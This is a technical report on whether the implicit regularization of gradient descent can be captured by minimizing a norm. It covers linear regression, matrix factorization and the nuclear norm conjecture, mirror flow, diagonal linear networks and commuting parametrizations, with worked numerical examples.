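# Whether implicit regularization can be captured by minimizing a norm

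## What is implicit regularization, and why was it expected to minimize a norm?

Implicit regularization, or implicit bias, is the tendency of a training procedure to reach some solutions rather than others that fit the training data equally well, when no penalty term in the training objective explains it. It matters most for neural networks, which often have many more adjustable parameters than training examples and can therefore fit the same examples in many ways. Since the mid-2010s, theorists have looked for a formula that predicts which of these solutions gradient descent reaches. An early and popular proposal was that it reaches the one that minimizes some norm, which is a measure of the solution's size.

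### More parameters than examples

A model with parameters w has a training loss L(w), which is zero when the model's outputs match every training label and positive otherwise. A model is overparameterized when it has more parameters than training examples. Such a model usually has infinitely many parameter settings with L(w) = 0, which form the zero-loss set. Any two settings in this set give the same outputs on the training data but may give different outputs on every other input.

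Gradient descent lowers the loss L by repeatedly moving the parameters w against its gradient, w(t+1) = w(t) − η∇L(w(t)), where η is the step size. Stochastic gradient descent, the usual version in practice, estimates the gradient from a random batch of examples at each step. As the step size approaches zero, the path becomes a smooth curve that obeys dw/dt = −∇L(w), a limit called gradient flow. Many theorems in the subject concern gradient flow because it is often easier to analyse (Vardi, 2022, *On the Implicit Bias in Deep-Learning Algorithms*).

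Explicit regularization, the traditional way to choose among solutions, adds a penalty to the loss. One example is weight decay, which penalizes a multiple of the sum of the squared weights and so accepts a slightly worse fit in exchange for smaller weights. Statisticians long considered some such restraint necessary for large models, since a model that can fit anything will also fit noise. Two sets of experiments made that view hard to defend for neural networks.

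In *In Search of the Real Inductive Bias*, Neyshabur, Tomioka and Srebro (2014) trained networks with a single hidden layer on MNIST (handwritten digits) and CIFAR-10 (small photographs), increasing the number of hidden units. On MNIST, 32 units were enough to reach zero training error. By the classical account, adding more should have increased the test error, but it kept falling. To test whether larger networks did better only because they could represent the true pattern more accurately, they relabelled the data with the outputs of a tiny network (4 hidden units for MNIST), which any larger network could represent exactly. The test error still fell with size, even after they randomized five percent of the labels. They used no penalty and ran training to convergence. Since they judged that most zero-loss settings of a large network would overfit badly, they proposed that the optimizer was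 finding solutions of low "complexity", for some notion of complexity, "perhaps norm".

Two years later Zhang, Bengio and colleagues (2016), in *Understanding deep learning requires rethinking generalization*, replaced the labels of the training images with random ones and changed nothing else. A convolutional network with about 1.65 million parameters fitted all 50,000 CIFAR-10 training images perfectly, and its test accuracy was 9.78 percent, about chance for ten classes. With the true labels, the same network reached 89.05 percent with data augmentation and weight decay, and 85.75 percent without them. Because the network could fit random labels, the size of the model class cannot account for the good result on real ones. Nor can the explicit regularizers, which added only a few points, so the optimizer was the obvious place to look next.

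### Norms, quasi-norms and rank

A norm assigns to each vector v a number ‖v‖ that is zero for the zero vector and positive for every other vector. It satisfies ‖cv‖ = |c|·‖v‖ for every number c, and the triangle inequality ‖u + v‖ ≤ ‖u‖ + ‖v‖. For example, the vector (3, 4) has Euclidean (ℓ2) norm √(9 + 16) = 5 and ℓ1 norm 3 + 4 = 7.

A quasi-norm keeps the other rules of a norm but relaxes the triangle inequality to ‖u + v‖ ≤ c(‖u‖ + ‖v‖) for some fixed constant c ≥ 1. For example, (√|v₁| + √|v₂|)² gives (1, 0) and (0, 1) size 1 each and their sum (1, 1) size 4, which breaks the ordinary triangle inequality but satisfies the relaxed one with c = 2.

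For matrices the useful measures come from singular values. A matrix maps the unit circle (in higher dimensions, the unit sphere) to an ellipse, and the singular values are the half-lengths of the ellipse's axes. The rank is the number of singular values that are not zero, which equals the number of linearly independent rows. The Schatten-p measure adds up the p-th powers of the singular values and takes the p-th root of the sum. It is a norm for p ≥ 1 and a quasi-norm for p < 1. With p = 1 it is the nuclear norm (older papers say trace norm), the plain sum of the singular values. With p = 2 it is the Frobenius norm, which is also the Euclidean norm of the matrix read as one long vector. Two small matrices show how much depends on p:

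| | Identity matrix, rows (1, 0) and (0, 1) | All-ones matrix, rows (1, 1) and (1, 1) |
|---|---|---|
| Singular values | 1 and 1 | 2 and 0 |
| Rank | 2 | 1 |
| Frobenius norm (p = 2) | 1.41 | 2 |
| Nuclear norm (p = 1) | 2 | 2 |
| Schatten-½ quasi-norm | 4 | 2 |

The identity has a smaller Frobenius norm than the rank-one matrix, the two have equal nuclear norms, and the rank-one matrix has a much smaller Schatten-½ quasi-norm. The claim that training minimizes a norm therefore means little unless the norm is specified.

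Rank is neither a norm nor a quasi-norm. It satisfies the triangle inequality but fails the scaling rule. Doubling the all-ones matrix doubles any norm or quasi-norm of it, but its rank stays 1. Much of the literature uses the nuclear norm as a convex substitute for rank, and minimizing either one often gives the same matrix. The results can differ, though, and the difference matters a great deal later in this report.

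### Linear regression, where the answer is exact

Take n training examples with input vectors x₁, …, xₙ and labels y₁, …, yₙ, and a linear model that predicts ⟨w, xᵢ⟩, the sum of the products of corresponding coordinates. Let the number of coordinates exceed n, and suppose that some w fits all the labels. With the squared loss L(w) = ½ Σ(⟨w, xᵢ⟩ − yᵢ)², the gradient is

∇L(w) = Σ(⟨w, xᵢ⟩ − yᵢ) xᵢ.

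Whatever w is, this gradient is a weighted sum of the input vectors. Every step therefore moves w by a combination of inputs, and a path that starts at zero stays among such combinations for ever. Suppose it converges to a zero-loss point w*. Any other zero-loss point makes the same predictions on the training inputs, so it has the form w* + z with ⟨z, xᵢ⟩ = 0 for every i. Since w* is a combination of the xᵢ, it is perpendicular to z, and Pythagoras' theorem gives

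‖w* + z‖² = ‖w*‖² + ‖z‖².

Every other solution has a larger Euclidean norm, so gradient descent from zero finds the minimum-norm solution. From a different start w(0), the same reasoning applies to the displacement w* − w(0), so gradient descent ends at the zero-loss point nearest to w(0).

Gunasekar, Lee and colleagues (2018), in *Characterizing Implicit Bias in Terms of Optimization Geometry*, point out that the same argument holds for any step sizes, as long as the path converges to zero loss, and for gradients computed from random batches. It also holds if the squared loss is replaced by any loss with a unique, finite minimum at the correct label. Adding momentum, which carries part of the previous step into the next, doesn't change the solution either if the path starts at zero. The starting point is the only remaining choice that affects the solution.

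An example with one equation and two unknowns shows all of this. Suppose the only training example has input (1, 2) and label 5, so the zero-loss set is the line w₁ + 2·w₂ = 5. The gradient is always a multiple of (1, 2). From (0, 0) with step size 0.1, gradient descent moves to (0.5, 1), then to (0.75, 1.5), and keeps halving the remaining error as it approaches (1, 2). With step size 0.2, it reaches (1, 2) in one step. This solution has the smallest norm, √5 ≈ 2.24, compared with 2.5 for (0, 2.5) and 5 for (5, 0). If gradient descent starts at (1, 0) instead, it moves in the same direction but ends at (1.8, 1.6), whose norm of about 2.41 is not the smallest. That point is the solution closest to (1, 0), at a distance of about 1.79, compared with 2 for (1, 2).

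Zhao (2026), in *From Approximation to Emergence*, compares this with an explicit penalty. Ridge regression adds (λ/2)‖w‖² to the squared loss, and its solution tends to the same least-norm point as λ shrinks to zero. In the example, the ridge solution is (1, 2) times 5/(5 + λ), which is shorter than (1, 2) for any positive λ and equals it in the limit. Gradient descent from zero therefore reaches the same limit without a penalty term in the loss.

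### The hope for a norm in every architecture

The proof relies on two facts special to linear models. The gradients stay in one fixed subspace, and the zero-loss set is flat and perpendicular to it. In a neural network, the available gradient directions change as the weights change, so neither fact holds. Razin and Cohen (2020), in *Implicit Regularization in Deep Learning May Not Be Explainable by Norms*, describe a widespread hope that the result for linear regression would still carry over if the Euclidean norm were replaced with some other norm or quasi-norm, possibly a different one for each architecture and optimizer. They trace this hope to the 2014 paper by Neyshabur, Tomioka and Srebro. In a more general form, which Vardi uses for regression, the goal is to find a regularizer, meaning a function R such that whenever gradient flow reaches zero loss, it reaches a point that minimizes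 R over the zero-loss set.

One decent reason to expect implicit regularization to minimize a norm came from networks whose hidden units are linear. Such a network multiplies its input by a matrix W = VUᵀ, where U and V hold the weights of the two layers. Limiting the number of hidden units limits the rank of W, and learning under a rank limit is computationally intractable for most losses. Limiting the size of the weights instead limits the nuclear norm of W, which equals the smallest value of ½(‖U‖² + ‖V‖²), in Frobenius norms, over all factorizations W = VUᵀ. Neyshabur and colleagues stressed in 2014 that the nuclear norm is convex, leads to tractable problems and comes with generalization guarantees. If optimization kept the weights small, one mechanism would explain both why large networks generalize and why local search can train them. The number of hidden units would then hardly matter,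 and the ideal network would be infinitely wide with a bounded norm.

The other reason for expecting a norm came from the optimizer. Neyshabur, Tomioka and colleagues (2017), in *Geometry of Optimization and Implicit Regularization in Deep Learning*, observed that each optimization method has its own measure of distance. Gradient descent takes the steepest step when steps are measured in the ℓ2 norm, and coordinate descent, which changes one parameter at a time, does so for the ℓ1 norm. Different optimizers should then regularize differently. They also saw that the Euclidean norm of the weights is an awkward choice for networks of rectified linear units (ReLUs), which output max(0, z) for an input z, because multiplying the weights into such a unit by ten and dividing the weights out of it by ten changes the norm but not the function the network computes. For a unit with one incoming weight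 of 2 and one outgoing weight of 3, this raises the sum of squares from 13 to about 400. Their alternative, the path-norm, multiplies the weights along each route from input to output (here 2 × 3 = 6, before and after) and takes a norm of the list of products.

But the simplest version of the optimizer argument was wrong. Gunasekar and colleagues ran steepest descent with respect to the ℓ4/3 norm on a regression problem with two equations and three unknowns. It did not reach the solution nearest the starting point in that norm, even in the limit of infinitely small steps. So we can't simply infer the regularizer from the optimizer, even for a linear model. The inference works better for classification losses, where the margin between the classes replaces the norm of the solution. The regression result left open whether implicit regularization minimizes some less obvious norm.

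### What a norm would be good for

If training minimized a known norm, one could predict its outcome without running it. This already works for linear regression. When the inputs, written as the rows of a matrix X, are linearly independent, the least-norm solution is Xᵀ(XXᵀ)⁻¹y, which can be computed directly. Zhang and colleagues solved the kernel version of this system for MNIST in under three minutes on a workstation and got a test error of 1.2 percent, without gradient descent or regularization. A norm for neural networks would give theorists a comparably short theory, describing the result of millions of parameter updates with one function and the data.

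Norm minimization would also connect training to existing results on generalization. Norm-based bounds limit the gap between training and test error for all predictors whose norm is below some value, however many parameters they have. Vardi notes that standard bounds of this kind can explain generalization in linear regression once we know that gradient flow minimizes the Euclidean norm.

This second benefit is weaker than it sounds, because a smaller norm need not mean better predictions. When Zhang and colleagues preprocessed the MNIST images with a wavelet transform, the norm of the least-norm solution rose from about 220 to 390 while the test error halved. The two norms belong to different features, so the comparison does not test the claim about which solution training selects. Sterkenburg, Herrmann and Romeijn (2026) raise a more general objection in *Benign Interpolation and Occam's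 Razor*. They know of no theorem that links the low norm of an individual model to generalization in the way that classical theory links the simplicity of a class to it. The known norm-based bounds use a trained model's norm to define a class of models and then prove something about the class, and they are typically vacuous when the model fits its data exactly. A correct R would therefore identify which solution training selects, but why that solution predicts well is a separate question whose answer also depends on the data.

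### Matrix completion as the test case

Theorists settled on matrix completion as a model because it is simpler than a real network, but the linear regression proof still fails for it. The task is to fill in the hidden entries of a matrix when only some of its entries are revealed. The revealed entries are the training set, the hidden ones are the test set, and the loss is half the sum of squared errors on the revealed entries. Any matrix that matches the revealed entries therefore has zero loss, whatever values it has in the hidden positions.

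Suppose a 2-by-2 matrix has 2 and 1 in its first row and 1 at the start of its second, with the last entry hidden. Training the four entries directly from zero leaves the hidden entry at 0, because it never receives a gradient. As in linear regression, this solution has the least norm, here the Frobenius norm, but training has learned nothing about the hidden entry. Minimizing the nuclear norm instead sets the hidden entry to 0.5, which makes the second row half the first and the matrix rank one. Razin and Cohen recount that, under suitable technical conditions and with enough revealed entries, minimizing the nuclear norm recovers a low-rank matrix exactly.

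Matrix factorization changes only the parameters. One writes W = W₂W₁ and runs gradient descent on the entries of the two factors, which amounts to training a linear neural network with one hidden layer; more factors give a deeper network. The factors are large enough that their product can be any matrix, so the zero-loss set, seen as a set of matrices W, is the same as before. The path is different. If G is the gradient of the loss with respect to W, gradient flow on the entries of W obeys dW/dt = −G, while gradient flow on the factors gives

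dW/dt = −(W₂W₂ᵀG + GW₁ᵀW₁).

G is zero at the hidden positions, but multiplying it by the factors generally gives nonzero values there, so the hidden entries change. The speed and direction of the change now depend on the current weights, as in a deep network.

Gunasekar, Woodworth and colleagues (2017), in *Implicit Regularization in Matrix Factorization*, tried this on symmetric 50-by-50 matrices, using random linear measurements instead of single entries. For a hidden matrix of rank 2, they took 300 measurements, far fewer than the 1,275 free entries. Gradient descent with small steps, starting close to zero, recovered the matrix well even though nothing limited the rank, and its solution had nearly the lowest nuclear norm of any matrix that fit the measurements. The solutions still had low nuclear norm with only 25 measurements, too few to recover the matrix, so the bias did not depend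 on having enough data for recovery. Taking larger steps or starting farther from zero led to different solutions. The group conjectured that with a full-size factorization, in the limit of tiny steps and a starting point near zero, the regularizer is exactly the nuclear norm.

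## What would count as describing training by an explicit objective?

In the nuclear norm conjecture, as in many later claims, one function determines which solution training reaches, whatever the measurements are. Whether a given theorem proves such a claim, or a given counterexample refutes it, depends on how the claim is stated.

### One function for every data set

Fix a model, a loss, a starting point and a training method. For a data set S, let Z(S) be the zero-loss set and w(S) the point where training ends. The standard demand is that there is a regularizer R, fixed before anyone sees the data, such that for every S on which training converges to zero loss,

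R(w(S)) ≤ R(w) for every w in Z(S).

*Implicit Regularization in ReLU Networks with the Square Loss* (Vardi and Shamir, 2020) uses this form for single neurons. The requirement is conditional, so a data set on which training gets stuck doesn't count for or against R. Linear regression started from zero meets the requirement with R(w) = ‖w‖. *Implicit Bias of Gradient Descent on Reparametrized Models* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2022) proves a broader theorem of the same form for linear models whose coefficients are functions of other, trained parameters. For a certain class of these functions, a single convex R works for every data set and depends only on the parametrization and the starting point.

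There has to be a single R that training minimizes on every data set. If R can differ between data sets, the claim holds for any training procedure, because one can set R to 0 at the solution found and to 1 everywhere else. Vardi and Shamir mention this trivial regularizer in a footnote. It can't be used to predict the solution, because it can only be written down after training.

In the standard order, the same R has to work for data sets whose zero-loss sets overlap, so the claim can be refuted. Suppose that points p and q both fit data sets A and B, but training on A ends at p and training on B ends at q. The first run requires R(p) ≤ R(q), and the second requires R(q) ≤ R(p). So R(p) = R(q), and R cannot explain why either run ended at one point rather than the other.

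*Limitation of Characterizing Implicit Regularization by Data-independent Functions* (Zhang, Xu and colleagues, 2022) gives a numerical example with a single sigmoid unit, which outputs a/(1 + e^(−wx)) for an input x and trained numbers w and a. Data sets A and B each contain one example. A has input 1 and label 1, and B has input 12.307 and label 1.400. Each zero-loss set is a curve in the (w, a) plane, and the two curves cross near (0.08, 1.92) and (0.92, 1.40). From the start (0.922, 2.868), gradient flow on A ends near the first crossing and gradient flow on B ends near the second. Because both runs begin at the same point, letting R depend on the start does not remove the conflict. The group found that start by tracing the two paths backwards from the crossings, so the example shows that such conflicts are possible but doesn't show that they are common.

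The order of the two phrases also affects what a refutation must show. The claim that some norm works for every data set is false if each norm fails on at least one data set. Razin and Cohen prove a stronger result for matrix factorization, that all norms and quasi-norms can fail on the same set of revealed entries.

### Regularizers that pass without explaining anything

A constant R also meets the standard requirement, since every zero-loss point minimizes a constant. Zhang, Xu and colleagues therefore distinguish a strong and a weak form of success. In the strong form, the solution is the only minimizer of R over the zero-loss set, as in linear regression. In the weak form, it need only be one of the minimizers, so a constant R always qualifies. This is why an impossibility theorem may conclude that R must be constant on some region, rather than that no R exists.

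Some regularizers are not constant and still explain very little. Let R be 0 at every point that training can reach from the given start on some data set, and 1 at every other point. This R passes the weak test, and it is more informative the more of the space training cannot reach. Balancedness is a practical example. Take a network with one hidden ReLU, which outputs v·max(0, ⟨w, x⟩). Vardi and Shamir recall that gradient flow keeps ‖w‖² − v² constant, so a path that starts very near zero ends with |v| almost equal to ‖w‖. In the limit of a zero start, the function R = |‖w‖² − v²| is therefore zero at every solution that training reaches. But the ReLU rescaling described earlier can balance such a network without changing any of its outputs. So balancedness constrains how the weights are shared between the layers, but not the predictions on new inputs.

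Dauber, Feder and colleagues (2020), in *Can Implicit Bias Explain Generalization?*, propose a way to tell how much a regularizer R explains. They consider the set of all parameter settings whose training loss and R are both no higher than those of the trained solution. R accounts for the trained solution's good predictions if an arbitrary member of this set would also predict well. If the set also contains many bad predictors, something else must account for the good predictions. They consider only "admissible" regularizers, which excludes constants and some pathological functions. In the earlier regression example, where the zero-loss set is the line w₁ + 2·w₂ = 5, the set is just the point (1, 2) if R is the Euclidean norm and the whole line if R is a constant.

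### Which limit comes first

The phrase "the point where training ends" needs clarifying for models that multiply weights together. If both factors of a matrix factorization start at exactly zero, both gradients are zero and the weights never change. Theorists therefore start from a fixed matrix times a small positive number α and study what happens to the solution as α shrinks. By convention, they take the limit in training time first, training to the end for each α, and then take the limit of the endpoints as α goes to zero.

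Li, Luo and Lyu (2020), in *Towards Resolving the Implicit Bias of Gradient Descent for Matrix Factorization*, work through a case that shows why the order matters. They reveal every entry of a symmetric matrix with nonnegative eigenvalues, factorize it as UUᵀ and start UUᵀ at α times the identity. Each eigenvalue σ of the learned matrix then moves towards its target μ according to dσ/dt = 2σ(μ − σ), which gives

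σ(t) = αμ / (α + (μ − α)e^(−2μt)).

For fixed positive α and μ, σ tends to μ over time, and the model fits the data. If time is fixed instead, σ tends to 0 as α shrinks, and the model learns nothing in that limit. With μ = 1 and t = 5, σ is about 0.96 when α = 0.001 and about 0.02 when α = 0.000001. σ rises at roughly t = log(1/α)/(2μ), so cutting α by a factor of a thousand delays the rise by about 3.5 units of time when μ = 1. A theorem about the double limit is therefore a good guide to a real run only if α is small and the run is long enough for that α.

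In that example the wrong order gives a model that does not fit, but in classification both orders can give a model that fits, with different regularizers. Moroshko, Woodworth and colleagues (2020), in *Implicit Bias in Deep Linear Classification*, study diagonal linear networks, in which each hidden unit receives input from only one unit in the previous layer, and let both the starting scale and the training time go to infinity. If the scale goes to infinity first, the ℓ2 norm describes the bias. If time does, the bias is described by the ℓp measure with p = 2/D, where D is the number of layers, which favours solutions with few nonzero coefficients. They find that some of this limiting behaviour appears only at training losses far below 10⁻¹⁰⁰, so a correct theorem about the limit can poorly describe any run that is feasible in practice.

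### When there is no minimizer

The endpoints may also have no limit. The original conjecture of Gunasekar and colleagues is only that if the endpoints tend to a limit as α goes to zero, and that limit fits the data, then the limit has the least nuclear norm. A run whose weights grow without bound therefore does not contradict the conjecture, even though it goes against the idea that training keeps a norm small.

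Razin and Cohen use a 2-by-2 matrix with 1 in the two off-diagonal positions, 0 at the bottom right and a hidden entry z at the top left. Its determinant is −1 for every z, so every matrix that fits has rank 2. The singular values are 1 and 1 at z = 0, and about 10.1 and 0.1 at z = 10. As z grows, the matrix gets arbitrarily close to rank one but never reaches it. A continuous stand-in for rank therefore has a greatest lower bound over the zero-loss set but no minimizer. Saying that training "minimizes" such a quantity has to mean that the quantity tends to this lower bound as the loss tends to zero. By contrast, keeping any norm near its least value keeps z in a bounded interval.

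Because a counterexample at infinity could be dismissed as a technicality, Razin and Cohen also change the 0 to a small nonzero number ε, which keeps their lower bounds on the norms finite. For any given norm and suitable starting points, they can choose ε so that the solution's norm exceeds the smallest possible one by as much as they like. But the choice of ε depends on the norm, so this version gives a failing data set for each norm rather than a single data set for all of them.

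With the usual classification losses, the weights normally diverge, because the loss approaches zero only as they go to infinity. Theorists therefore describe the limit of the weights' direction, w/‖w‖.

### Weaker demands

According to *Compressive Sensing* (2026), a text on sparse recovery and its relations to deep learning, we should not expect a simple minimization problem to characterize implicit regularization in every case. When no function R meets the standard requirement, one can change R's input, how accurate R must be, or what R may depend on.

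R can be a function of the weights or of the predictor they compute. A penalty on weights induces a penalty on predictors, where R(f) is the smallest norm of any weights that compute f. Penalizing the squared weights of a two-layer linear network induces the nuclear norm in this way. A sharp R over predictors lets a user work out the outputs on new inputs. An R over weights may give more information about the inside of the network without determining its outputs, as with balancedness.

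A second option is to accept an R that is right only up to a constant factor. Vardi and Shamir prove such a result for the single ReLU neuron, with the Euclidean norm and a factor of 2. A factor of 2 only slightly weakens generalization bounds based on norms, but it is too imprecise to predict exactly which solution training reaches. On the line w₁ + 2·w₂ = 5, the points whose norm is at most twice the minimum form a segment about 7.7 units long, which includes (0, 2.5) as well as (1, 2).

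R can also depend on the set-up, meaning the algorithm, the initialization and the parametrization. A user knows all three before training, so such an R still makes real predictions. In linear regression the distance ‖w − w(0)‖ already depends on the start. Vardi gives the analogue for mirror descent, a variant of gradient descent whose geometry comes from a convex function ψ, its potential. There R is the Bregman divergence

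D(w, w(0)) = ψ(w) − ψ(w(0)) − ⟨∇ψ(w(0)), w − w(0)⟩,

which is half the squared distance when ψ is half the squared Euclidean norm. The dependence can be strong. In certain diagonal networks trained with the squared loss, R goes from the ℓ1 norm to the ℓ2 norm as the starting weights grow, though the network computes the zero function at every one of these starts. On the same line, this moves the predicted solution from (0, 2.5) to (1, 2).

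Dependence on the data is harder to control, since it makes the trivial regularizer possible again. Vardi and Shamir suggest looking for an R that depends on the data "in some simple way", but they don't define simple. R could, for instance, depend on the inputs but not the labels, so the same R would have to work for every labelling. Dauber and colleagues consider an R that depends on the distribution of the examples but not on the particular sample, so a user could work it out once and apply it to each new sample. Another option is to keep R fixed and restrict the data. Vardi cites a proof by Boursier, Pillaud-Vivien and Flammarion that gradient flow on a two-layer ReLU network minimizes the ℓ2 norm of the weights when the training inputs are orthogonal and the initialization meets certain conditions.

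| Version | What has to hold | What a user could predict |
|---|---|---|
| Standard, strong | One fixed R; the solution is its only minimizer for every data set | The exact solution |
| Standard, weak | One fixed R; the solution is among its minimizers | A set that contains the solution, possibly the whole zero-loss set |
| Over predictors | R depends only on the function computed | Outputs on new inputs, if the minimizer is unique |
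| Approximate | R at the solution is within a constant factor of its least value | A bound on size, and often on test error |
| Set-up-dependent | R may change with the start, architecture or optimizer | The solution, for a known set-up |
| Data-dependent | R may change with the data, under a stated restriction | Depends on the restriction; nothing if there is none |
| Restricted data | One R works for data sets that meet a condition | The solution, once the user has checked the condition |
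| Shared property | Every solution has the property, but so do many other points | That property only |
| Limiting | R tends to its greatest lower bound as the loss tends to zero | The trend of a run, even if the weights diverge |

A negative result for one version does not always carry over to another. Any R over predictors is also an R over weights, because it can be applied to the predictor that the weights compute. So a proof that every R over weights must be trivial also rules out useful functions of the predictor. A proof that no norm of the product matrix works is narrower, because it does not rule out functions of that matrix that are not norms, or functions of the separate factors.

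## When does an explicit objective describe the outcome exactly?

The proof for linear regression uses the fact that each step moves the coefficients by a combination of the input vectors. The same argument works if the gradient of some convex function of the coefficients moves this way instead. Azulay, Moroshko and colleagues (2021), in *On the Implicit Bias of Initialization Shape*, observed that every exact regularizer then known for linear models with the squared loss came from this argument, except those for networks so wide, or with such large starting weights, that their features barely change.

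### Mirror flow

Mirror flow is mirror descent in the limit of infinitely small steps. For a strictly convex potential ψ, it obeys

d∇ψ(w)/dt = −∇L(w), or equivalently dw/dt = −[∇²ψ(w)]⁻¹∇L(w),

where ∇²ψ, the Hessian, is the matrix of second derivatives of ψ. With ψ = ½‖w‖² the Hessian is the identity and the equation is ordinary gradient flow. Other potentials make w move more easily in some directions than in others, by amounts that depend on w.

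Since ∇L for a linear model is a combination of the inputs, adding up the first equation over a whole run that ends at a zero-loss point w* gives

∇ψ(w*) − ∇ψ(w(0)) = ν₁x₁ + … + νₙxₙ

for some numbers νᵢ, which we don't need to know. Now consider a different problem, minimizing the Bregman divergence D(w, w(0)) over the zero-loss set. The first-order conditions, also called the Karush–Kuhn–Tucker (KKT) conditions, require the solution to fit the data and the gradient of D there to be a combination of the xᵢ. That gradient is ∇ψ(w) − ∇ψ(w(0)), so w* meets both conditions. Since D is strictly convex in w, no other point does.

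Pythagoras' theorem also has a counterpart here. For every other zero-loss point v,

D(v, w(0)) = D(v, w*) + D(w*, w(0)),

because v − w* is perpendicular to all the inputs. Gunasekar and colleagues proved the result in 2018 under the same conditions on the loss and on convergence as for gradient descent. If the path starts at the minimum of ψ, then D equals ψ up to a constant, and the regularizer R is ψ itself.

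### Training the square roots of the coefficients

Suppose that wᵢ = xᵢ² and that gradient flow acts on the xᵢ (here trained numbers, not inputs). By the chain rule,

dwᵢ/dt = −4wᵢ · ∂L/∂wᵢ,

so a coefficient moves slowly while it is small, and log wᵢ changes at the rate −4 ∂L/∂wᵢ. Up to the factor of 4, this is mirror flow with the negative entropy ψ(w) = Σ(wᵢ log wᵢ − wᵢ) as its potential, because the gradient of ψ has entries log wᵢ. Li and colleagues open their paper on reparametrized models with this example.

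On the equation w₁ + 2·w₂ = 5, the gradient with respect to w is always a multiple of (1, 2), so under the squared parametrization log w₂ rises exactly twice as much as log w₁. From w = (1, 1), the path can therefore reach only points of the form (k, k²). Solving k + 2k² = 5 gives k ≈ 1.35, so the path ends near (1.35, 1.82). Gradient descent on w itself ends nearby, at (1.4, 1.8). The endpoints are much farther apart when both methods start from (0.01, 0.01). Gradient descent on w ends close to (1, 2), while the squared parametrization multiplies w₁ by about 15.6 and w₂ by about 242 and ends near (0.16, 2.42).

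The divergence explains the difference. For a start at (a, a) it is, up to a constant,

log(1/a)·(w₁ + w₂) + Σ(wᵢ log wᵢ − wᵢ).

As a shrinks, the first term dominates. Because w₁ and w₂ are squares, they cannot be negative, so their sum is the ℓ1 norm. The endpoint therefore approaches the least-ℓ1 solution, (0, 2.5). w₁ ends at about 1.6√a, which is still 0.0016 when a is one millionth.

### Diagonal linear networks

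Squares can only represent nonnegative coefficients. Woodworth, Gunasekar and colleagues (2020), in *Kernel and Rich Regimes in Overparametrized Models*, studied the parametrization wᵢ = uᵢ² − vᵢ², which allows either sign and is equivalent to a two-layer diagonal linear network. If every uᵢ and vᵢ starts at α, the network initially computes the zero function, but its gradients are not zero.

Under gradient flow, log uᵢ and log vᵢ move by equal and opposite amounts. This makes wᵢ = α²(e^s − e^(−s)) = 2α² sinh(s), where s is the i-th coordinate of a combination of the input vectors. Solving for s gives arcsinh(wᵢ/2α²), which must be the i-th entry of the potential's gradient. Integrating gives

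Q_α(w) = α² Σ q(wᵢ/α²), with q(z) = 2 − √(4 + z²) + z·arcsinh(z/2).

Near zero, q(z) is about z²/4, so Q_α ranks solutions by their ℓ2 norm when the coefficients are small compared with α². For large z, q grows like |z| log|z|, and as α shrinks this leads to the ℓ1 norm. On the line w₁ + 2·w₂ = 5, most of the change happens between α = 1 and α = 0.1:

| Starting weight α | Endpoint | ℓ1 norm of the endpoint |
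|---|---|---|
| 10 | (1.00, 2.00) | 3.00 |
| 1 | (0.92, 2.04) | 2.96 |
| 0.1 | (0.16, 2.42) | 2.58 |
| 0.01 | (0.02, 2.49) | 2.51 |

The ℓ1 limit is generally harder to reach than the ℓ2 limit. Woodworth and colleagues prove that an α growing polynomially with the required accuracy is enough for the ℓ2 solution, but their guarantee for the ℓ1 solution requires an exponentially small α. They suggest that this is why it has been hard to show the small-start limit clearly in matrix factorization experiments. However, the ℓ1 guarantee can require a much smaller α than necessary. On the line above, it requires α below about 0.00000002 to come within 10 percent of the least ℓ1 norm, though α = 0.1 already comes within 4 percent.

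The starting scale also determines how much data the model needs. If only r of the d true coefficients are nonzero and the inputs are Gaussian, the ℓ1 solution needs on the order of r log d examples to predict well, while the ℓ2 solution needs on the order of d.

Azulay and colleagues extended the formula to networks whose two layers have separate weights. For each coefficient, the sum of the two layers' squared starting weights replaces the common scale, so shrinking one layer's starting weights while the other's stay large does not lead to the ℓ1 norm. These formulas all assume gradient flow. *Implicit Bias of (Stochastic) Gradient Descent on Deep Linear Diagonal Networks* (2026) treats finite steps as a perturbation of mirror descent. In *Never Saddle for Reparameterized Steepest Descent as Mirror Flow*, Jacobs, Zhou and Burkholz (2026) note that the endpoint theorem does not apply to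 sign descent, a simple stand-in for the Adam optimizer.

### Commuting parametrizations

In general, the coefficients are some function w = G(x) of the trained parameters. If J is the matrix of first derivatives of G, gradient flow on x gives

dw/dt = −JJᵀ∇L(w).

This is mirror flow if JJᵀ is the inverse Hessian of one convex function along every path from the start. One obstacle is that different parameters can give the same w but different values of JJᵀ. For instance, if w = uv, then JJᵀ = u² + v². Setting (u, v) to (1, 1) or (2, ½) gives w = 1 in both cases, but JJᵀ is 2 in the first and 4.25 in the second.

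Li and colleagues found a condition that removes the obstacle. Writing Gᵢ for the i-th coefficient as a function of x, they compute the Lie bracket

[∇Gᵢ, ∇Gⱼ] = ∇²Gⱼ∇Gᵢ − ∇²Gᵢ∇Gⱼ.

Under mild conditions, the Lie bracket of ∇Gᵢ and ∇Gⱼ is zero everywhere exactly when moving along ∇Gᵢ and then ∇Gⱼ always leads to the same point as moving in the reverse order. A parametrization is commuting if all its brackets are zero. In that case, x depends only on its starting point and the accumulated gradient μ = −∫∇L(w)dt, not on the order in which the gradient accumulated. For a given start, w is therefore a function of μ, and Li and colleagues show that this function is the gradient of a convex function Q. The potential R is the convex conjugate of Q, so ∇R maps w back to μ. Hence ∇R(w) changes at the same rate as μ, −∇L(w), as mirror flow requires. The theorem also assumes that J has full rank, which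 excludes xᵢ = 0 when wᵢ = xᵢ².

The squared and diagonal parametrizations commute because each coefficient has its own parameters. The two factors in each product of the bracket are therefore nonzero only in different coordinates, so the product is zero. For quadratic parametrizations Gᵢ(x) = ½xᵀAᵢx with symmetric Aᵢ, the brackets are zero exactly when the matrices Aᵢ commute.

Commuting is sufficient for a potential to exist, but the condition proved necessary is slightly weaker. Suppose that from every start there is a potential that works for all losses, including losses that change during training. Then moving along the brackets, or the brackets of brackets, must leave w unchanged to first order, but the brackets need not vanish. Li and colleagues conjecture that this weaker condition is also sufficient.

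They also prove a converse, that every mirror flow with a smooth potential is a gradient flow under some commuting parametrization. In one dimension, the trained parameter x is the length along the w-axis after stretching it by the factor √ψ″(w). For ψ″ = 1/(4w), the factor is 1/(2√w), and integrating it gives x = √w, which is the squared parametrization w = x² again. In higher dimensions, the construction uses Nash's embedding theorem, which places any curved space inside a flat space of high enough dimension without changing the lengths of curves. The Hessian of the potential defines these lengths, and the parametrization is the inverse of the embedding.

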